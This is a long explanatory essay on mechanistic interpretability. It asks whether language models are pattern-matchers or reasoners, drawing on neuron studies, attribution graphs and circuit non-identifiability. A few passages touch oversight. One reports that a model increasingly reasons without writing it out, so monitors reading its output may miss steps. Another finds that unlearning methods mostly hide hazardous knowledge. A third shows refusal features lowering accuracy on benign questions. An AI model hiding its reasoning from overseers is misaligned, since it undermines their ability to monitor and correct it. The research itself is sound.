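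One such head isn't enough to distinguish all the distances that matter. For example, the first one the researchers describe gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters are left. The model solves this by combining several heads with different rotations.

Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it expects to write. It represents these two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. A straight boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, which makes it simple for later components to decide whether to break the line. The researchers drew such a boundary from average activations. On real text, it ranked a random line break above a random other token 91% of the time.

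Interventions confirmed the main steps. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count made the model's predictions much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the count in the aluminum prompt with a different one could change whether the model broke the line. The researchers also found something like an optical illusion. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a place to start counting from. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, some of the counting heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

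Others have looked for the mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar features for position in the line. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Anthropic's, so some of the details may be specific to Claude.

The model follows much the same steps as a programmer would, but it stores and compares the numbers very differently. A programmer's code would store 42 in binary and subtract it from 50, whereas the model compares the two numbers by rotation. The small network that adds modulo 113 also works by rotation, so this may be a natural method for a system built from vectors. It is unlike digital software, but people have built calculating devices on the same principle, such as the circular slide rule, on which the user turns one scale against another.

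In some respects the mechanism resembles a brain more than a program. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features that track the character count to place cells, which are active when an animal is in a particular place. They compare the features that track the remaining space to boundary cells, which respond at a particular distance from a wall. The count features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, much as human perception of number becomes less precise for larger numbers. The researchers call these parallels suggestive and imperfect, but the parallels make it harder to argue that a mechanism unlike software must be unlike anything in nature.

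Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar contrast in the Othello network. A conventional program could store neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses and use explicit rules to identify neighbours. In the network, the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and in a two-dimensional projection they roughly form the board's grid. Beckmann and Queloz didn't test whether the network uses this layout, and part of it might come from how they measured it.

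### Several mechanisms for one answer

Most programs have one routine for each job, but language models often have several that run at the same time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda describes what probably happens when a model names Michael Jordan's sport. The model looks up facts about Jordan, but the word "Jordan" by itself also makes "basketball" more likely, as does the fact that basketball is a common sport. Another rule might favour football because it is more popular. These influences add up to one answer. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" both through Texas and by a direct association with Dallas.

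Beckmann and Queloz think we should ask which mechanisms a language model uses for a particular task, rather than whether language models as a whole are sophisticated or simple, because a general procedure and a crude association can both contribute to the same answer. They see this mixture as a difference from human cognition.

The contrast with ordinary software is real but not absolute, since engineers also build systems that combine the votes of several methods. It is less clear that models differ from people in this respect. Dehaene and Naccache describe the brain as a collection of specialised processors that run in parallel. But their processors have different jobs, such as vision and movement, whereas Beckmann and Queloz are concerned with different mechanisms for the same job. Researchers also can't trace a person's answer about basketball as they can a model's. Nanda points out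 that they can rerun a network under identical conditions with a single internal change, which is impossible with a human brain. We therefore know much more about the parallel mechanisms in models than about any in people.

### Spaghetti code

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that conventional training gives networks a poor internal structure even when the networks perform well. They call this structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms in different contexts for what should be one concept. Entanglement means that things that should be independent affect each other, so changing the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the leaves in the background.

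Their evidence comes from small networks that each produce a single image. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so the researchers can display what every neuron does as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used conventional training to make another network produce exactly the same image. The bred network had largely separate parts for separate aspects of the image, while the trained one was disorganised. Gradually changing individual weights was a much better way to vary the image's underlying concepts in the bred network than in the trained one.

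This clearly shows that identical outputs don't guarantee similar mechanisms. But as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it is only an analogy for language models. A network trained on one picture gains little from developing a reusable concept, whereas a language model's training data contains the same concepts in millions of contexts. Kumar and colleagues give addition as an example of a concept that might be fractured, but Claude 3.5 Haiku used its entry for 6 and 9 in several unrelated contexts. The Othello network is a better example of fracture because it has separate rules for different parts of the board, though those rules all contribute to a single internal representation of the board.

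Kumar and colleagues compare fractured representations to spaghetti code, which is full of special cases and copied passages that do the same job in slightly different ways. They compare the ideal to clean, modular software. If their hypothesis is right for language models, it supports the heuristics version of the claim, because each copy of a rule would work only in its own context. Such a model would be hard to understand, but it would still resemble ordinary software, because people often write spaghetti code.

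### The comparison with biology

Anthropic's researchers often compare their work to biology, and Lindsey and colleagues called their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The idea is that training shapes a model much as evolution shapes an organism. Nanda, who used to work at Anthropic, explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that both processes make a huge number of small improvements, and neither favors results that people can understand. Biologists have nevertheless learned a great deal about organisms without laws as elegant as those of physics.

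The comparison explains why a model might contain redundant parts and why nobody has a specification for it. It is also useful for choosing a research method. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the line-break mechanism by probing for quantities they expected the model to represent, and made little progress. They succeeded after examining which features the model actually had.

A mechanism with complicated origins can still be familiar. Evolution produced the heart, which works as a pump. Training produced induction heads and trigonometric addition, which are familiar procedures, but also the less familiar rotating curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Knowing that nobody designed a mechanism therefore doesn't help much in judging whether it resembles software or human thought.

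There is some reason to expect that many mechanisms will be hard to understand, and the cases researchers have explained can't rule this out. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because the mechanisms are more likely to be clear. That is a sensible way to make progress, but the explained mechanisms may be clearer than the rest as a result.

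## Can single neurons be read, and would that make the whole model simple?

Researchers chose many of the mechanisms described so far because they expected them to be easy to understand. They could avoid this bias by examining a model's neurons without selecting the clearest ones, and counting how many a person can understand. Most researchers gave up on neurons after 2020, but four studies from 2026 suggest they gave up too early. If those studies are right, a language model may look like a huge collection of pattern detectors that people can label, which is roughly what many people mean by a scaled pattern-matcher.

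### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the accepted explanation for such neurons, meaning that unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has too few of them. If so, this particular combination reveals almost nothing, because many other combinations would have worked equally well. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts, and studied the resulting features instead of the neurons.

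Early attempts to read neurons in language models were discouraging too. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recounts two from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, add that researchers also moved away from neurons because representations seemed to change from one layer to the next and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons.

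### Small circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers had usually compared learned features with the numbers in an MLP layer's output, each of which is a sum of contributions from every neuron in the layer. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own responses instead.

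They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". To test a circuit, they set all the neurons outside it to their average activations and measured how much remained of the margin between the right and wrong verbs:

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit − margin with no neurons) ÷ (margin of the whole model − margin with no neurons).

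If these margins were 4.6 for the circuit, 1 with no neurons and 5 for the whole model, the faithfulness would be (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.9. The researchers also disabled only the circuit, which should destroy the margin if the circuit contains everything that matters.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the layers' output numbers. With a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, circuits of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests and were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also studied questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that small groups of neurons carried the step from the city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the answer.

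These results remove one reason for preferring features to neurons. But the verb sentences followed four simple templates, and 200 neurons could control a verb even if none of them had a function a person could name.

### The neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the prompts would probably conclude that the neuron has two unrelated functions. Researchers have often relied on automatic descriptions of when neurons activate, but one such description of this neuron doesn't mention John.

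The arithmetic differs slightly from that of the simple neuron described at the start, because neurons in most current models compare the residual stream x with two patterns, g and u:

response = f(g · x) × (u · x), and the neuron adds response × v to the stream.

The function f leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative numbers into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −2, the response is about −8, so the neuron adds about −8v to the stream. If g · x is −4 instead, the gate is closed and the neuron adds almost nothing. A neuron can therefore push the stream in the direction v or the opposite direction, and researchers call the two signs of its response its poles. Whenever the John neuron's gate is open, its response is negative, so in practice it pushes the stream in the direction −v, which makes "John" more likely.

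The neuron has a clear but odd function. The software and the evangelist have little in common except a name, so the neuron seems to represent a word rather than a person. Its label also doesn't explain how the model arrived at "John" as the answer. Earlier components must have identified what the prompt was about and passed on a signal that opens the neuron's gate.

In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They interpreted the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which shows only what a model could put into words. They also responded to the other two reasons for abandoning neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to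 the fact, so knowledge can be spread across neurons and still be readable.

### How many neurons have one main job?

In an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its most famous evidence, including some that Cammarata helped to publish. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

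Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. When Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than a particular kind of car, whereas superposition predicts that they would combine more unrelated things. This is fairly strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for that network, though it doesn't settle the matter for language models.

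For language models, Cammarata relies partly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages count poles rather than whole neurons, so a neuron with two unrelated poles can count as two successes.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. It is a problem for the word-statistics version of the claim, because the neuron came to respond to a phrase that means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

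The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the *Titanic*, but more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Whether it has one job depends on how many weak activations one includes and how broadly one defines the job. The 1.7% and 90% figures also come from different models and standards, so the rise between them is not a direct comparison. With enough ingenuity, a person can find something in common between almost any two things, so a better test is whether a description predicts how a neuron will respond to new text.

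Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran such tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to distinguish from, say, a passage about Colorado.

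In their next, harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, then replaced its responses with ones that a model had predicted token by token from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. The result applies to strong activations, which also have the most influence on the rest of the model. Using the descriptions, the team also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the team accepts that some have unrelated functions.

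Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers contain many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. To find out how many neurons matter at once, the team kept only the 320 strongest responses among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, and set the others to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

A model with readable neurons may still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a similar kind of compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater. Linsefors doesn't expect it among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, researchers can study neurons directly but may still need features to interpret the stream that connects them.

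### Larger models and unfamiliar text

The sparsity figures in Tigges and colleagues' study come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) therefore tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in prediction error and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

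| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew from about 37,000 to about 1.3 million, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

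This finding is more relevant to whether the whole model is simple than to whether single neurons can be read. Explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model to this standard would mean accounting for about 286,000 neurons. That doesn't make any single neuron harder to read, and we would expect a larger model to use more detectors, since it knows more and predicts better.

inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% figure looks better than it should. It leaves out the shared expert, a block that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai could reduce this to 12%.

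The router may make neurons look more selective too. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of token, the expert's neurons have little chance to respond to anything else. inneratom-ai grouped tokens by similarity in two mixture-of-experts models, without using the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

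Even the 2.9% rise is hard to interpret. Discussing sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that a method might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still increase the prediction error only slightly. The J-space experiments are a good reason to take this seriously, because removing the J-space's contents barely affected most ordinary predictions but ruined the model's answers to two-step questions. However, Tigges and colleagues report that removing the weak activations had only modest effects on their model's capabilities, which is more reassuring than the average error alone.

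In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire team used and suggests some harder ones, including gibberish, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and randomly generated systems whose behaviour the model must learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should tell us more than reading the prompt would. If a neuron labelled "Colorado" activates on an article about Denver, its label tells us little that we couldn't have guessed from the article. Unfamiliar material would also be a better test of the pattern-matching claim, because narrow rules and general procedures should give different results on it.

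Other researchers doubted that Cammarata's essay changes the larger picture. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that the field understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Cammarata was estimating the share of neuron poles that have a job someone can name, while Hilton was estimating how much of the model's working anyone can explain.

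### From readable neurons to the whole model

A person can know what every part of a machine does without knowing how the machine works. For example, a NAND gate is an electronic component that outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Engineers can build a processor from these gates. That description of the gate is complete, but it applies equally to the gates in a pocket calculator and in a chess computer. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* makes a similar point about neural networks. Researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs, but they don't know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

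A labelled neuron is more informative than a gate, since a label like "Texas" indicates what the neuron is about. It is more like a named variable in a program. Variable names help programmers a lot, but two programs with the same names can do different things.

Suppose a model has four neurons labeled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". If "Dallas" and "capital" directly activate "say Austin", the model is using a stored association. If "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "say Austin", it is working in two steps. The labels are the same in both cases, so even a complete list of them can't show whether the lookup version of the claim or one of its rivals is correct. Lindsey and colleagues could distinguish the two cases only by intervening on the Texas step.

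A list describing every neuron in a large language model wouldn't be simple. The largest Gemma 3 model has 1.3 million neurons, so a list with 15 words for each would contain about 20 million words, and it would still leave out the connections between neurons.

Combinations of neurons also matter. In the small model that Geva and colleagues studied, the word that a layer favoured was usually not the top word of any single neuron in it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons chosen by their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their outputs. These neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One possible reason is that the classifiers can use information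 that no single neuron carries. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question.

All four studies focus on MLP neurons, but much of the best evidence for general procedures comes from attention heads, such as induction heads and the symbol-handling heads in Llama3-70B. A description of every neuron would not cover these heads.

The heuristics version of the claim predicts many detectors for particular things, and readable neurons fit that prediction well. But a general procedure also needs detectors for its inputs and outputs, such as the "ends in 6" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit. To tell a general procedure from a collection of narrow rules, researchers have to check whether different cases use the same connections. For example, questions about Dallas and Oakland might use the same machinery to turn a state into its capital, or each might have its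 own path to an answer.

Researchers can follow such connections more easily between readable neurons than between features in an approximate stand-in for the model, but they must still decide which groups of connections count as one mechanism. CarolusRenniusVitellius argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026) that the field still lacks a clear account of what a circuit is, and that this is a deep source of confusion. Without such an account, two researchers could agree on every neuron's label and still disagree about whether they were looking at one procedure or many separate rules.

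## How far can these findings be trusted?

Researchers disagree about what counts as one mechanism. They also choose which cases to report, and a wrong explanation can pass some of their tests. These problems can make a model look either more sophisticated or simpler than it is.

### The cases that researchers report

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The examples they highlight come from that quarter, and they write that even there they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the examples existence proofs and acknowledge that the limits of their tools have biased the sample.

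One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about everything a model does. If a model answered every question by looking up a stored reply, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California could not have changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". But we can't tell from such examples how often a model works in steps. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose prompts at random and find a way to classify the cases they can't yet explain.

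The bias could favour either side. Graphs made of readable features probably show tidy procedures better than they show many weak, overlapping rules, so the unexplained prompts may depend mostly on heuristics. They may instead depend on abstract computations that the features do not capture.

For similar reasons, failing to find an intermediate step is weak evidence that the model skipped it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions add so much noise to the J-lens that they corrupt its average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, detects intermediate steps more reliably, mostly by discarding the groups of activations that give poor readings. The original lens may therefore have missed steps that the models took.

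### The stand-in model

The stand-in model behind these attribution graphs has 30 million features. For each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the stand-in and the original model. An error node shows how much the features missed, but nobody can interpret what it contains. The researchers then remove the less important features and group the rest by hand, so the final diagram also depends on their judgement.

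A stand-in can miss a lot. In 2024, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a single layer of a language model made it predict text about as poorly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolation, and it doesn't apply directly to the work of Lindsey and colleagues, who used a different kind of stand-in.

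The stand-in also copies its attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed. A graph can therefore show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to one word rather than another. In some tasks, the answer depends mostly on that choice. For example, Llama3-70B completes "ink, horn" with "ink" largely by selecting which earlier word to attend to.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied attention directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 129 two-choice questions that the model normally answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with features for refusal, which made attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Turning down one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

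Lindsey and colleagues check their graphs by intervening on the original model, and they choose their labels and groups before measuring the results. However, some of the agreement is automatic, because they hold activations in the earlier layers at the altered values. This guarantees that features in those layers show the direct effects the graph predicts. They regard the predicted change in the model's output as the most important check because the method doesn't guarantee it.

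### Features in untrained networks

If a method finds equally convincing features in a trained network and an untrained one, those features are poor evidence of what training produced. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model described each feature and used the description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activated it.

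In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. In most of them, a word such as "Denver" still enters as the same vector every time. The random layers transform that vector but don't erase the difference between "Denver" and other words. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "Denver", and it would be accurate to call that feature a detector for the word.

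Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers, while later-layer features in trained models responded to a wider range. A high score for a feature's description therefore doesn't show that the feature is abstract. Another common measure, how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations, was also similar for trained and random models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that the Google DeepMind team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve a measure of this kind and didn't learn much.

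These results don't undermine every feature. A random network would not be expected to respond in the same way to the Golden Gate Bridge's name in several languages and to photographs of it. Its output is also gibberish, so swapping features wouldn't make it name the right state capital. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess games in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

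### Several explanations for one network

Features describe activations in isolation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, so researchers need circuits to explain behaviour. But more than one circuit may explain the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a tiny network they trained to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

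There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1:

(A or B) and not (A and B).

Another is to check for each of the two acceptable cases:

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

Both formulas are right for all four possible inputs, so researchers can't tell them apart by behaviour. Looking inside the network may not help either. Suppose one neuron adds the two inputs. A researcher who wants to interpret it as a logic gate has to decide which responses count as 1.

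| Inputs | Neuron's response | If 1 and 2 count as 1 | If only 2 counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first choice, the neuron computes "A or B", and under the second it computes "A and B". Both interpretations fit every input.

Méloux and colleagues' network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways.

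Researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed a value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even interventions didn't show which algorithm was the correct explanation.

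The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number of explanations fell when they trained one network to compute more logic gates, up to four. A language model does many things with the same neurons, which may rule out some rival explanations. It also accepts far more than four inputs, so researchers have more chances to find one on which two explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

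To claim that a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate values. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if this mapping can be as complex as one likes, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible output, some activations produce it.

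Roughly, a powerful enough mapping can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select new activations that lead to the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed this on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. With a complex mapping, interventions on language models with random weights gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, even though these models can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match.

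The problem doesn't arise if researchers allow only linear mappings, which is a good reason to trust the linear probes of the Othello board more than the earlier nonlinear ones. But a linear mapping can miss information that a model stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite the helix for numbers as evidence that models store some information this way. They see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be.

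### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually label a feature by reading ordinary text that activates it, so they may mistake a feature that only detects familiar patterns for part of a general procedure. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, suspects that they have made this mistake with "arithmetic circuits" and "adder neurons", and that these may be coordinated pattern matching that depends on the course of training rather than genuine computational subroutines. Testing the model on unfamiliar inputs would help distinguish the two, because a general procedure should still work on them.

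Zhang shows that models can explain a procedure correctly and still fail to follow it. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, described how to compare decimals but judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. However, a wrong answer doesn't show whether a circuit that produces right answers is genuine.

To support the claim about circuits, Zhang cites a study in which the attention heads carrying out an algorithm changed during training, although the algorithm seemed stable. This is weak evidence, because a program remains the same when it runs on a different processor. Zhang accepts that the inference "requires further validation".

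Two older cases better show why findings should be tested on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The sentences that most strongly activated one neuron shared a clear pattern, but in a different dataset the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. Those components performed less well when the task's format changed slightly.

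Later experiments counter the objection in some cases. Some of Li and Webb's small transformers still applied their rule when words appeared in roles they had never had in training. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced an intermediate result inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model continued the calculation with the new number, which a circuit tuned to the original expression would not be expected to do. The experiment by Goel and colleagues is less relevant because, although it shows that one feature matters across 129 questions, the questions all have the same format.

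These results don't cover every mechanism. Swaps involving small numbers failed in another of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, and the arithmetic experiments did not replicate on Qwen. Zhang's criticism remains reasonable for any circuit that researchers have tested only on the kind of prompt where they found it.

### Can there be a short account of a huge model?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can explain a leading model accurately and briefly enough to be understood. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If such an explanation were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary would also omit unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and handling those cases accounts for much of a model's complexity. They compare models to the weather,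 which meteorologists don't try to predict by tracking every molecule.

This is a strong argument against a short account of everything in a model, but some of a model's parameters store facts, which take up space without making its methods complicated. Similarly, an enormous telephone directory can't be condensed into a paragraph, but one sentence can explain how to use it. An induction head takes only a few lines to describe, however large the model is. The argument also applies to the sceptics' claim, because "a scaled pattern-matcher" is a very short account of a very large model.

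One reader replied to Hendrycks and Hiscott with results from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Removing features one at a time had almost no effect for 13 of the 15 tested. But when the reader's team grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. These figures come from a brief comment and deserve little weight, but they suggest that researchers can use the same tools to study larger units, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Cammarata disagrees more directly with Hendrycks and Hiscott's pessimism and thinks readable neurons make the outlook much better than many had feared, but calls this a working hypothesis.

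Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). The Anthropic team's main long-term goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses more on research that could help with safety within 18 months, and on describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

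One of Lindsey's reasons for putting urgent work first is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers who read only what a model writes may miss more. Putting urgent work first makes a complete account from Anthropic less likely in the near future, but it doesn't imply that a full explanation is impossible.

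### The findings that hold up best

The most reliable findings are those where researchers changed something inside the original model and correctly predicted a particular new output. For example, Prakash and colleagues made a model answer "beer" by copying activations between two stories. That answer was wrong for both stories' questions, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce it. Comparing the chosen change with random ones strengthens such evidence, as when Beckmann and colleagues compared chosen intersections with random ones in the Manhattan model.

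A drop in performance after researchers remove a component is harder to interpret, because many kinds of damage can lower performance. A model may also retain knowledge that it no longer seems to have. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to remove hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide it instead.

Probes and descriptions of features are weaker evidence unless researchers show that the model uses what they have found. Estimates of how much of a model works in a certain way are weaker still, because nobody has a representative sample of its mechanisms. We can therefore be fairly confident that some models use reusable intermediate steps on some tasks, but much less confident about whether general procedures or narrow heuristics produce most of a model's behavior.

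## Can evidence from inside a model settle the question on its own?

If researchers overcame these problems and could explain every step a large language model takes on every prompt, they would know, for each task, whether it looks up stored answers, applies narrow rules or follows a general procedure. Some would probably still call it a pattern-matcher and others a reasoner, and both descriptions could be correct.

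### Levels of description

David Marr's three levels of description, which Kelly applies to language models, explain how this can happen. The levels are the task, the procedure and the physical machinery. Take the small network that adds modulo 113. Its task is to give the remainder when a sum is divided by 113. Its procedure is to turn numbers into angles and combine them. Physically, a chip multiplies and adds thousands of numbers. All three descriptions can be true at once, but we can't work out the other two from any one of them. A table of remainders would perform the same task with a different procedure, and the same chip could run a chess program.

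In logic, a system can match patterns at one level and reason at another. The rule modus ponens allows the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". A program can apply this rule to a list of statements by comparing strings of characters. If the list contains both "if P then Q" and "P", the program adds "Q". Given "if Rex is a dog, Rex is a mammal" and "Rex is a dog", it adds "Rex is a mammal". Every operation is pattern matching in the strictest sense, yet the program makes valid deductions. The attention heads that let Llama3-70B complete "ink, horn" with "ink" are similar, in that each head compares vectors and together they apply a rule to arbitrary words.

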